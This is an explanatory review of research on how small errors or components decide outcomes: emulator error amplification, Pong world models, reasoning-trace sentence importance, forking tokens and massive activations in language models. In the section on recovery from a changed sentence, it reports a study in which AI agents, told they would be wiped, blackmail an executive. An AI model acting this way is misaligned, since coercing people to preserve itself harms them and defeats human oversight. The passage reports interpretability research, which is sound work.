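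Some error growth is unavoidable in a chaotic system. The amplification ratio $\rho$ separates this growth from the emulator's own contribution. It is the real rollout error divided by the error that would have resulted if the emulator's actual one-step mistakes had grown under the Jacobian of the accurate numerical solver. The ratio was measured at one Lyapunov time, the time in which a small disturbance grows by a factor of about 2.7 on average (57 steps in this equation).

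One emulator of a related equation had a rollout error of 0.07 and the same hypothetical error, so $\rho$ was 1. Another emulator of that equation had a rollout error of 0.84 and a hypothetical error of 0.13, so $\rho$ was 6.4. Better derivatives could remove most of the second emulator's error but none of the first's.

They then fine-tuned emulators to match the solver's Jacobian in 74 runs across four equations, five architectures and two network sizes. They counted a run as improved if the rollout error fell by more than 10%. Only 1 of the 34 runs with a ratio of at most 1.25 improved, while all 20 runs with a ratio of at least 4 did. In those 20, the error fell by a factor of 8 for the smaller networks and 55 for the larger ones.

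Fine-tuning can reduce one-step accuracy. If it multiplies the one-step error by $c$ and removes all the excess amplification, the rollout error changes by a factor of about $c/\rho$. The median $c$ was 2.2 for smaller networks with $\rho$ above 1.25. At that value of $c$, an emulator with $\rho = 12$ would end up with less than a fifth of its original rollout error, but one with $\rho = 2$ would have a larger rollout error than before. Among the smaller networks with $\rho$ of at most 1.25, fine-tuning raised the rollout error by a factor of 1.7. In the larger networks, fine-tuning reduced one-step error to 0.68 of its former value, probably because their original training had not fully converged.

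The direction of the penalty also matters. A mismatch between the two Jacobians does harm only when it acts on the emulator's current error. These states have at least 256 values, so a penalty along random directions acts almost entirely on directions unrelated to the current rollout error. Bangera and Gupta instead applied the penalty along the emulator's actual error. This beat random directions in 28 of 35 comparisons, with 14% lower error in the smaller networks and 31% lower error in the larger ones.

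But adding random noise to the training inputs, a much simpler method, did about as well. Unlike the amplification ratio, it doesn't need derivatives of the solver, which many solvers cannot supply. Bangera and Gupta also chose the ratio's thresholds after seeing the results. Their emulators were tiny, with at most about 34,000 parameters, and they tested only one-dimensional equations, so nobody yet knows whether the same thresholds would work for a weather emulator.

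### The ball in Pong

The Atari game Pong is a simple case in which a small detail decides the outcome. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, a player scores when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's return is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

In the original 160 by 210 pixel image of Atari Pong, the ball is about 2 pixels wide and 4 high, or 0.024% of the area. World models for Atari usually work with 64 by 64 images, where the ball covers about one pixel in 4,096. If a model erases the ball and the error in that pixel is half the full brightness range, the mean squared error is $0.5^2/4096$, or 0.00006. Getting every pixel wrong by two brightness levels out of 255 would give the same mean squared error, but hardly anyone would notice that change, whereas neither player can score without the ball.

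Most of a Pong image never changes, so a network learns the background quickly. The ball covers few pixels, but it can then account for much of the remaining loss. That loss is tiny by this stage, though, and training has to reduce it alongside the other terms in the objective.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested the world models of five agents that had learned by alternating between real play, updates to their world model and practice inside it. They reproduced the agents, froze their world models and ran each model with the same outside player, which had learned in the real game. All five models made obvious mistakes. In the examples shown, the ball vanished, turned round in mid-air or bounced wrongly, or a paddle disappeared or did not respond to commands. The researchers judged the simulations by eye and did not report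 how often these mistakes occurred.

The simulations looked consistent when the agents' own players controlled the game, so the models were better in situations that those players tended to produce.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues trained a new player from scratch inside each frozen model and then had it play real Pong. The first two result columns in the table come from this test. The last two come from a later experiment with a different training procedure, so they are not directly comparable with the first two.

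| Agent | Original player | New player from the frozen model | Retrained model, ordinary loss | Retrained model, extra weight on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The drop extended beyond Pong. For each of the four agents tested, the new player scored lower than the original in at least 22 of 26 Atari games. One explanation is that a model that keeps receiving fresh data only needs to be right about situations close to current play. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training while the players continued to learn. Freezing badly hurt DreamerV3 but not Simulus, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap.

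For the later experiment, they used an image-segmentation network to mark the ball in 100,000 recorded steps. They then added the average squared error inside the marked region, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the training loss. Because the error is averaged over the region, the added term doesn't shrink when the ball is small. If the ball covers one pixel and the ordinary loss is an average over the image, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 raises that pixel's weight about 42-fold, and a $\lambda$ of 1 raises it about 4,100-fold.

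Giving the ball extra weight improved four of the five models by 5.8 to 12 points. STORM did not improve, probably because its main fault was that it failed to respond to the player's actions. No player came close to the original agents' best scores, so giving the ball too little weight was at most part of the problem.

The best weight varied with the model and the recordings. At $\lambda = 1$, the best setting for TWISTER, the players trained in DreamerV3, DIAMOND and Simulus scored about −21, worse than with no extra weight. On recordings from another agent, the best value changed for three of the four models that had improved. Lu and colleagues also chose each weight using the same test scores they report, with three training runs per setting, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

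### Where predicted returns go wrong

The Pong results suggest that a few moments in a game matter much more than the rest. To test this, Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, started a world model from a real situation, gave it a recorded series of actions and let it simulate 60 steps. A separate network, the detector, estimated the rewards from each pair of consecutive frames. Liu and Tang then replaced some of the simulated pairs with the corresponding real ones and measured how much closer the predicted return came to the true return.

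They called a step an event if the player gained or lost a reward or the game ended. Replacing the events and the steps next to them removed a median of 70% of the error in the return, across 44 combinations of world model and game. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%. Replacing the steps with the largest squared pixel error removed 15%, and choosing steps by two measures closer to human vision did no better. Pixel error was slightly lower at events than elsewhere, with a median ratio of 0.85. As the Pong arithmetic shows, a missing ball would hardly change an average over all pixels.

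In Pong itself the error was less concentrated. Events and their neighbours made up 3.5% of steps, or about two in every 60.

| World model | Error removed by replacing event steps | By replacing as many random steps | By replacing all non-event steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 41% | 5% | 46% |
| IRIS | 48% | 4% | 38% |
| Simulus | 63% | 4% | 23% |

A substantial part of the error thus came from steps at which nobody scored in the actual game, for example when a model predicted a false point. DIAMOND did this on a larger scale in Boxing, where its average predicted return was 6.67 and the true average was 2.31. Replacing the events in Boxing removed only 12% of the error. In Ms. Pac-Man, replacing events did not clearly reduce the error more than replacing random steps.

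Replacing frames is an intervention, but it measures influence only at the moment of the replacement, because the later simulated frames stay the same. If the ball drifts off course ten steps before it should reach the paddle, the method attributes the lost point to the moment of scoring. It finds where the error in the return appears, which may be some time after the original mistake.

The errors at events also affected decisions. Liu and Tang had models rank eight plans from each of 150 game states. With real frames at the events, the models ranked pairs of plans more accurately in all seven combinations that passed the reliability checks. The median normalised loss from not choosing the best plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141.

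Most missed events were absent from the simulation rather than mistimed. In the game Freeway, a basic model trained on squared error reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step and 15% within eight steps. A diffusion model, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise, reproduced 94% at the right step. In Pong, the diffusion model raised the share of rewards reproduced from 35% to 77% and halved the error in the return.

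Liu and Tang concluded that the improvement came from the diffusion model's network architecture. When they trained the same network on plain squared error, it still reproduced 95% of the Freeway rewards, and its return error was lower than the basic model's in all five games tested. Squared error favors a blurred average of possible futures, while a diffusion model generates one, but this difference does not seem to explain the improvement. At least in these games, a sufficiently good network can learn small decisive details from an ordinary loss, and reweighting the loss may matter most for networks that cannot learn everything.

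### Objective mismatch and value-aware models

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the underlying problem objective mismatch. The world model learns to predict accurately, while the player that uses it learns to maximise reward. The name comes from 2020 work by Nathan Lambert and others, who found that more accurate models often did not lead to higher returns. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers on the subject.

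A perfect model would of course predict returns perfectly, and a theorem limits how wrong the return can be when the model is slightly wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error (measured as a divergence between predicted and true probabilities) and the player behaves as in the training data, the error in the expected return is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

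Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is $100R_{\max}$. To guarantee an error below a tenth of that, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0000005. The bound must hold even if all the model's errors fall on the steps that matter most, so it gives very little information about a realistic model.

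One alternative is to train the model only on what affects value, the return that the player can expect from a given state. Let $V$ be the value, $s'$ the true next state and $\hat{s}'$ the predicted one. The simplest value-aware loss is

$$\big(V(s') - V(\hat{s}')\big)^2 \approx \big(\nabla V(s')^{\top}(s'-\hat{s}')\big)^2.$$

The approximation holds for small errors. It weights the error in each variable by how steeply the value changes with that variable, much as the methods for extreme events weight directions by their effect on a quantity of interest. In Pong, it gives no weight to a slightly wrong background colour but can give a lot to a misplaced ball, without anyone having to mark the ball by hand.

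Such losses help most when the model is too small to learn everything. Wei and colleagues describe a comparison in which weighting errors by the gradient of the value worked better than ordinary training when the network had few layers or the state included irrelevant variables. With a large enough network, the two methods reached similar solutions. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model that predicts rewards and values without having to reproduce the board or screen. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

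A value-aware loss is only as good as the value estimate, which is poor early in training and unreliable in unfamiliar states. In the simplest version, bad estimates can make the loss explode. A model could also make $V(\hat{s}')$ correct by predicting a completely different state that has the same value.

This last weakness becomes serious when the task changes. Once the ball in Pong is out of the paddle's reach, the point is lost, so value-aware training does not require the model to simulate the rest of the ball's path. If a new task rewarded bounces off the side walls, the model would have to learn that path. Training on many value functions and many ways of playing reduces the problem, because fewer models fit them all. In the limit, only the true environment fits, so the model can no longer leave out irrelevant details.

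A common compromise is to combine value prediction with another objective. TD-MPC, a method for controlling simulated robots, trains its model to predict values, rewards and its own internal summary of the next state. Wei and colleagues report that a TD-MPC model trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on new ones performed almost twice as well on the new tasks as one trained from scratch. Since the model learns more than values, this result does not show how well a purely value-aware model would transfer.

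## Sentences that change the course of a language model's reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Because the model runs on its own output, as a world model does in a rollout, an early sentence can change everything that follows. Models trained for reasoning write a trace of intermediate steps before they answer, often more than a hundred sentences long. Researchers score these sentences by their effect on the final answer.

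A sentence can predict a model's answer while having little effect on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether to interview job candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it went on to answer no 99% of the time, but the sentence's causal effect was minuscule because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified had a strong effect.

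### Forced answers and resampling

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared two interventions. The first, forced-answer importance, interrupts the model straight after a sentence and appends the opening words of a final answer, so the model has to answer at once. They did this 100 times at each sentence and compared the distribution of answers with the distribution one sentence earlier. Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

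$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is 0 when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they separate.

A forced answer has a horizon of zero, so it does not measure the effect of a sentence that helps only later. For example, a plan to solve an equation does not improve an immediate guess, even if the model would have gone on to solve it. The second intervention therefore lets the model continue. Bogdan and colleagues have the model write a new sentence $T_i$ in place of sentence $S_i$ and continue to a final answer $A'$. They compare 100 such rollouts with 100 that keep $S_i$ and end in an answer $A$.

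Many of the new sentences repeat the old one in other words, which reveals little about what would have happened without it. To remove them, Bogdan and colleagues convert both sentences into vectors with a small network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They keep a rollout only if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is below 0.8, the median in their data. The resulting score, counterfactual importance, is

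$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Suppose that a problem has two possible answers and the model gets it right 90% of the time after $S_i$. Of 100 replacements, 80 mean the same as $S_i$ and lead to 90% accuracy, while the other 20 lead to 30%. Accuracy over all 100 is 78%, and the divergence is 0.06. The filter keeps only the 20 that differ in meaning, so the comparison is between 30% and 90%, and the divergence is 1.03. The unfiltered score averages over replacements that change nothing, much as average ablation does for a rarely active part, while the filtered score is a conditional effect. The filtered score uses only 20 rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable when fewer than about 10 remain.

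They applied both measures to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Another language model labelled each sentence by its function.

Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance. But on the resampling measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that reversed course, scored higher than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A calculation changes the answer the model would give if forced to answer immediately, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. The evidence comes from only ten problems, all chosen because the model's answers to them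 varied.

### Counting the bits in 66666

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20 for five digits, but the first 6 becomes 0110, and its leading zero is not counted.

The model was at first heading towards the answer 20, and the share of rollouts that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model began to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this rise. Their accuracy was 0 because the model had not yet calculated anything new.

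Sentences 13 to 33 set up and worked out the conversion, which gives 419,430. The model then calculated the number of binary digits as

$$\lfloor \log_2 419{,}430 \rfloor + 1 = 19.$$

It noted the conflict with 20 in sentences 42 to 45, rechecked both calculations, and explained the mistake about leading zeros in sentence 66.

To trace links between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. Blocking sentence 12, which proposed rechecking the answer of 20, markedly changed the predictions for sentence 43, which pointed out the conflict, and for the explanation in sentence 66. Across the 20 traces, these effects correlated only modestly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Blocking measures only the direct effect of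 one sentence on another, and it puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

A sentence can also redirect the reasoning without leading to a correct answer. In a problem about page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

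### How few steps change the answer

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) use a simpler score, which reinforcement learning researchers call advantage. It is the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer when it continues from just after a step, minus the probability when it continues from just before it. They estimate each probability from 50 rollouts. In one geometry problem, a sentence proposing to check the set-up had no effect, while a similar sentence about one point's coordinates raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, because it uncovered a sign error in that point's position.

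A step counted as consequential if it was at least 95% certain to have changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, met this standard, and the share was even smaller when the model ran in its reasoning mode.

This is partly because the advantages of all the steps add up to the final probability minus the initial one. If a model is 95% likely to give a certain answer before it writes anything, the whole trace can add only 5 percentage points. Accordingly, solutions to easy problems had fewer consequential steps. In a test on moral judgements, 58% of responses had at least one consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt included a hint about the answer.

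Du and colleagues only partly confirm the ranking in *Thought Anchors*. Sentences that manage uncertainty were often consequential, but so were calculations in the reasoning mode's correct solutions. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two groups used different models, and Du and colleagues divided the traces into paragraphs instead of sentences. The scores also differ, since divergence rises even when probability moves between two wrong answers, whereas advantage counts only movement towards or away from one answer.

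Advantage also misses some steps that the answer depends on. If a model reliably writes a necessary calculation, resampling produces it again every time, so the calculation has zero advantage, even though a wrong result would make the answer wrong. Du and colleagues accept this because an observer learns nothing new from such a step about where the model will end up.

Consequential steps are hard to identify from the text alone. Du and colleagues trained language models to predict the scores and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. On problems like those in training, 55–60% of these steps in incorrect solutions were consequential, but only 8–16% of those in correct solutions were.

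### Recovery from a changed sentence

If a model leaves out an idea at one point, it may write the same idea a few sentences later. The filter in *Thought Anchors* checks only the immediate replacement, so a sentence can seem to have almost no effect because its content returned later. Macar and colleagues proposed a stricter score, which keeps only rollouts where nothing similar to the sentence appears later. They also count the rounds of resampling needed to remove the content, and call this number resilience.

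They tested these measures on a fictional scenario in which a company's AI agent learns from emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. The original filtered score was about the same for all types of sentence. On the stricter score, plans scored clearly higher than other types, while statements about the agent's survival scored only 0.001 to 0.003 and disappeared after about one to four rounds.

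The stricter score has a selection problem, however. Rollouts in which a plan never reappears are unusual, and the model may have dropped the plan because of something else it wrote, such as an ethical objection. Part of the measured effect would then be due to the objection.

A single change may also do little because the reasoning is redundant. If two sentences supply the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer intact, as with correlated variables in a forecasting model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the correct answer from other steps after an important one was changed. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced steps with corrupted versions, let the model continue, and scored each step by how reliably corrupting it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On ten questions,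 the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after dispensable steps were removed.

The choice of replacement matters as much here as in ablation. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to pause. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model had generated at that point, with the same kind of meaning, had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Models ignored 24.5% of the handwritten insertions and 11.4% of the self-generated ones. A test with handwritten edits can therefore make a trace look less influential than it is.

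Scoring one sentence at a time can also miss an influence that is spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues added hints toward wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and collected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer opening sections of these traces into prompts without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually with the length of the section, with no jump at any one sentence.

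### Forking tokens

A single token can also determine the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) define a forking token as one whose replacement with another probable token would lead to a very different outcome. To find these tokens, they generate a response by always taking the most probable token. At each position, they then try up to ten tokens with at least a 5% probability and generate 30 continuations from each. They weight the final answers by the probabilities of the texts that led to them, which gives a distribution of answers for each position. They then use a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in this distribution along the response. The method takes about a million tokens per response.

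They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At least one abrupt change occurred in 63% of responses when the task was to join the last letters of several names, in 43% for a broad knowledge test, and in none for a simple puzzle about coin flips. In one response, the model had to name an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Other abrupt changes occurred at seemingly trivial tokens. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by", and both were wrong.

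Bigelow and colleagues also looked at forks that the original response did not take. Depending on the task, a response had on average only a 13–33% chance of being completed without sampling a token that greatly changed the outcome. Small risks accumulate over a long text. If the risk at each of 200 tokens is 1%, the chance of avoiding it every time is 13%.

These probabilities depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At temperature $T$, each token's probability is proportional to its probability at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 gave the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8, which led to a different answer, 29%. The odds of 9 over 8 are 1.9 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 2.8 to 1 at 0.6, the temperature used in *Thought Anchors*. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes 9, so resampling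 would not show the fork.

Full resampling takes so much compute that many researchers use entropy instead, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) treats roughly the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy as forks, and reports that they account for nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning. But entropy does not measure whether the alternatives lead to different answers. For example, an even choice between "so" and "therefore" may change nothing, yet it has higher entropy (1 bit) than a 95% to 5% choice between two digits (0.29 bits) that may change the answer.

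*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens are often connectors such as "since" and "thus". According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers disagree on whether high entropy marks real forks in the reasoning or only uncertainty. The forking tokens also vary with training. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained models to judge whether two figures in a financial report refer to the same fact. Models that first learned from worked examples forked at tokens related to the task, while those trained by reinforcement learning alone tended to fork at generic words such as "but" and "because".

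### Likelihood shifts and credit for single tokens

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for a correct final answer and gives every token in the response the same credit. Researchers would like to give more credit to the tokens that earned the reward. One approach is to tell the model how the response turned out and measure how this changes the probability of each token it wrote:

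$$z_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, c, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $y_i$ the token, $y_{<i}$ the text before it, $x$ the problem and $c$ the added information.

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested whether these shifts identify useful tokens. They took 400 responses to 100 mathematics questions and scored each response twice, once with a message praising it as correct and once with a message condemning it as wrong. If the shifts reflected a token's contribution to a correct answer, the two messages should often have produced shifts in opposite directions. However, among the 8–10% of tokens that shifted noticeably under both messages, 91–96% shifted in the same direction.

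Large shifts occurred mainly on easily replaced words, such as "So", "But", "Wait" and "Therefore". The tokens that hardly shifted were mostly digits and mathematical operators, although these make up the calculation. He and colleagues concluded that the shifts measure sensitivity to the added message, not a causal contribution to the answer.

"Wait" may still have a large effect on the outcome, since the tokens were not resampled. The word often opens the kind of sentence that scored high in *Thought Anchors*. If the likely alternative is "But", the model may recheck its work either way, and the choice of word hardly matters. If the alternative is "Therefore", the model may finish with a wrong answer. Distinguishing these cases requires continuing the reasoning from each alternative, because a likelihood shift does not show what would follow.

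He and colleagues then reduced the credit for highly sensitive tokens during training, and their models outperformed models trained with the standard method on mathematics benchmarks. But *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* also reported good results from concentrating training on high-entropy tokens, which include some of the same connecting words. Better training results are therefore weak evidence about which tokens decide an answer.

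## Single weights, activations and experts whose removal breaks a language model

Changing a few numbers inside a language model can stop it from writing sensible text. The best-known examples are massive activations, a handful of values thousands of times larger than the rest.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports these extreme values in models of many sizes and families. For each token, the models keep a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer adds to. Sun and colleagues call a value in this list massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive. These were always in the same two channels (positions in the list), and only for the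 first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in the second layer and stayed almost constant until the last few layers.

### Zero or the mean

To find out whether the model needs these values, Sun and colleagues overwrote them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured the damage by perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

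where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each actual token $x_t$ after seeing the text before it. A model that always chose evenly among ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10. Because of the exponential, perplexity reacts strongly to local damage, as *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) points out, and a single token with a probability of zero makes it infinite. Sun and colleagues therefore also measured average accuracy on five question sets, where guessing would give about 40%.

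| Model | Measure | Original | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | 5.47 | Infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm.

The mean works as a replacement because massive activations hardly depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. That deviation is about 700 times the median value, but it has little effect because the model divides each token's values by their root mean square before every block of computation. The massive values make up nearly all of this divisor and rise and fall together, so the division cancels most of their variation. Setting them to zero shrinks the divisor and scales up everything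 else on that token. Later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, which is an extreme case of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Zeroing massive activations breaks the model, but replacing them with their means has little effect, because the model depends on these values being present and not on their varying with the input. Since they are nearly constant, they carry almost no information about the text, so mean ablation gives them a predictive contribution near zero however much the network depends on them. Derivatives would be misleading too, because the division in normalization also cancels most of the effect of a small change.

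The values are constant on the tokens where they occur but vary enormously across all tokens, and this variation distorts the scores of sparse autoencoders.

### Models that hardly notice

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. The table shows some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
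|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean worked well in every model, but the effect of setting them to zero ranged from nothing to total collapse, even between two sizes of Gemma 2. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. Models in which the activations appear and vanish suddenly, staying flat in between, tended to degrade most, with exceptions such as Gemma-7B. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

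Models that also process images vary in a similar way. *Mind the Spike* (2026) suppressed massive activations on image tokens in ten such models. Eight behaved almost as before, but the other two wrote substantially different free-form answers.

### From one weight to the first token

Massive activations come from the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In LLaMA-style models it computes

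$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the rescaled input and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Each internal unit therefore multiplies two weighted sums of the same input. If both sums respond to the same direction, the product grows with the square of the input along it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found such pairs in LLaMA 2 7B, together with unusually large weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ that pass the product on to the massive channels.

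*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the trigger for massive activations to a single input channel. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 on the first token and at most about 1 on the others. Squaring raises this ratio from nearly 9 to more than 70. When the channel's value is large, one internal unit supplies almost the entire output, and that unit's column of $W_{\text{down}}$ has the same shape as the massive activation. When Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in channel 894, but not if it was in either of two other channels.

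They dispute the assumption in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that SiLU leaves the relevant values nearly unchanged. This was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input and very few weights control it. A weight that connects the dominant unit to a massive channel is a bottleneck because without it the large product never reaches the hidden state.

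*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations emerge in one layer rather than gradually. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the value persists until a late block adds roughly the same amount with the opposite sign.

In between, it affects attention, through which a token collects information from earlier ones. The softmax function turns a score for each earlier token into a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary tokens often had negative scores, while tokens with massive activations had slightly positive ones. If 100 ordinary tokens score −5 and the first token scores 1, the first token receives 80% of the weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It supplies nearly the same vector every time, so the model can use it to add a constant and take little from the other tokens. If the first token's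 score also fell to −5, the ordinary tokens would receive 99% of the weight, and the model would mix in content it normally leaves out.

### Super weights

Super weights are single weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. Mengxia Yu and others named them and located them by tracing spikes in the activations. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the weights that Yu's group had listed to zero in five models, then tested the models on ordinary text and on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions.

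| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Removing two of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. The positions of the weights that produce the largest spikes do not depend much on the text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights were among them in all 1,000 passages.

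Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from the same type of matrix in five further models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights do not exist in every language model, but the experiment cannot show this because it changed both the models and the method of selecting weights. Two of the five were LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, whose perplexity rose to 6,249 and 18,441 when Owen and colleagues set their massive activations to zero. These models may well have super weights that are not their largest weights. Gemma-2-9B, another of the five, barely changed in either test. The result does show that a weight's size poorly predicts its influence, since removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm even though they were larger than those in OLMo-1B.

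### Why multiple choice understates the damage

OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but it kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing on ARC-Easy. The model's answer to each question is whichever of the four options has the lowest perplexity, so only the ranking of the options matters. Suppose a model gives the right answer a log-probability of −5 and the others −8, −9 and −10. If damage lowers all four by 20, the model still gets the question right, although it would now almost never write that answer unprompted.

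It remains unclear why OLMo-7B preserved the order of the answers so well. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the small drop to the larger model's capacity, but size alone is not a good explanation, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large and fell to chance.

### Training only the important weights

Subramanian and colleagues used ARC-Easy to test whether training only the few weights that matter most to a model is an efficient way to adapt it to a new task.

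| Weights trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 super weights | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| 4,096 super weights | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 super weights and their neighbours | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same matrices | 64.2% | Not tested |
| Low-rank update of the attention matrices | 66.9% | 77.3% |

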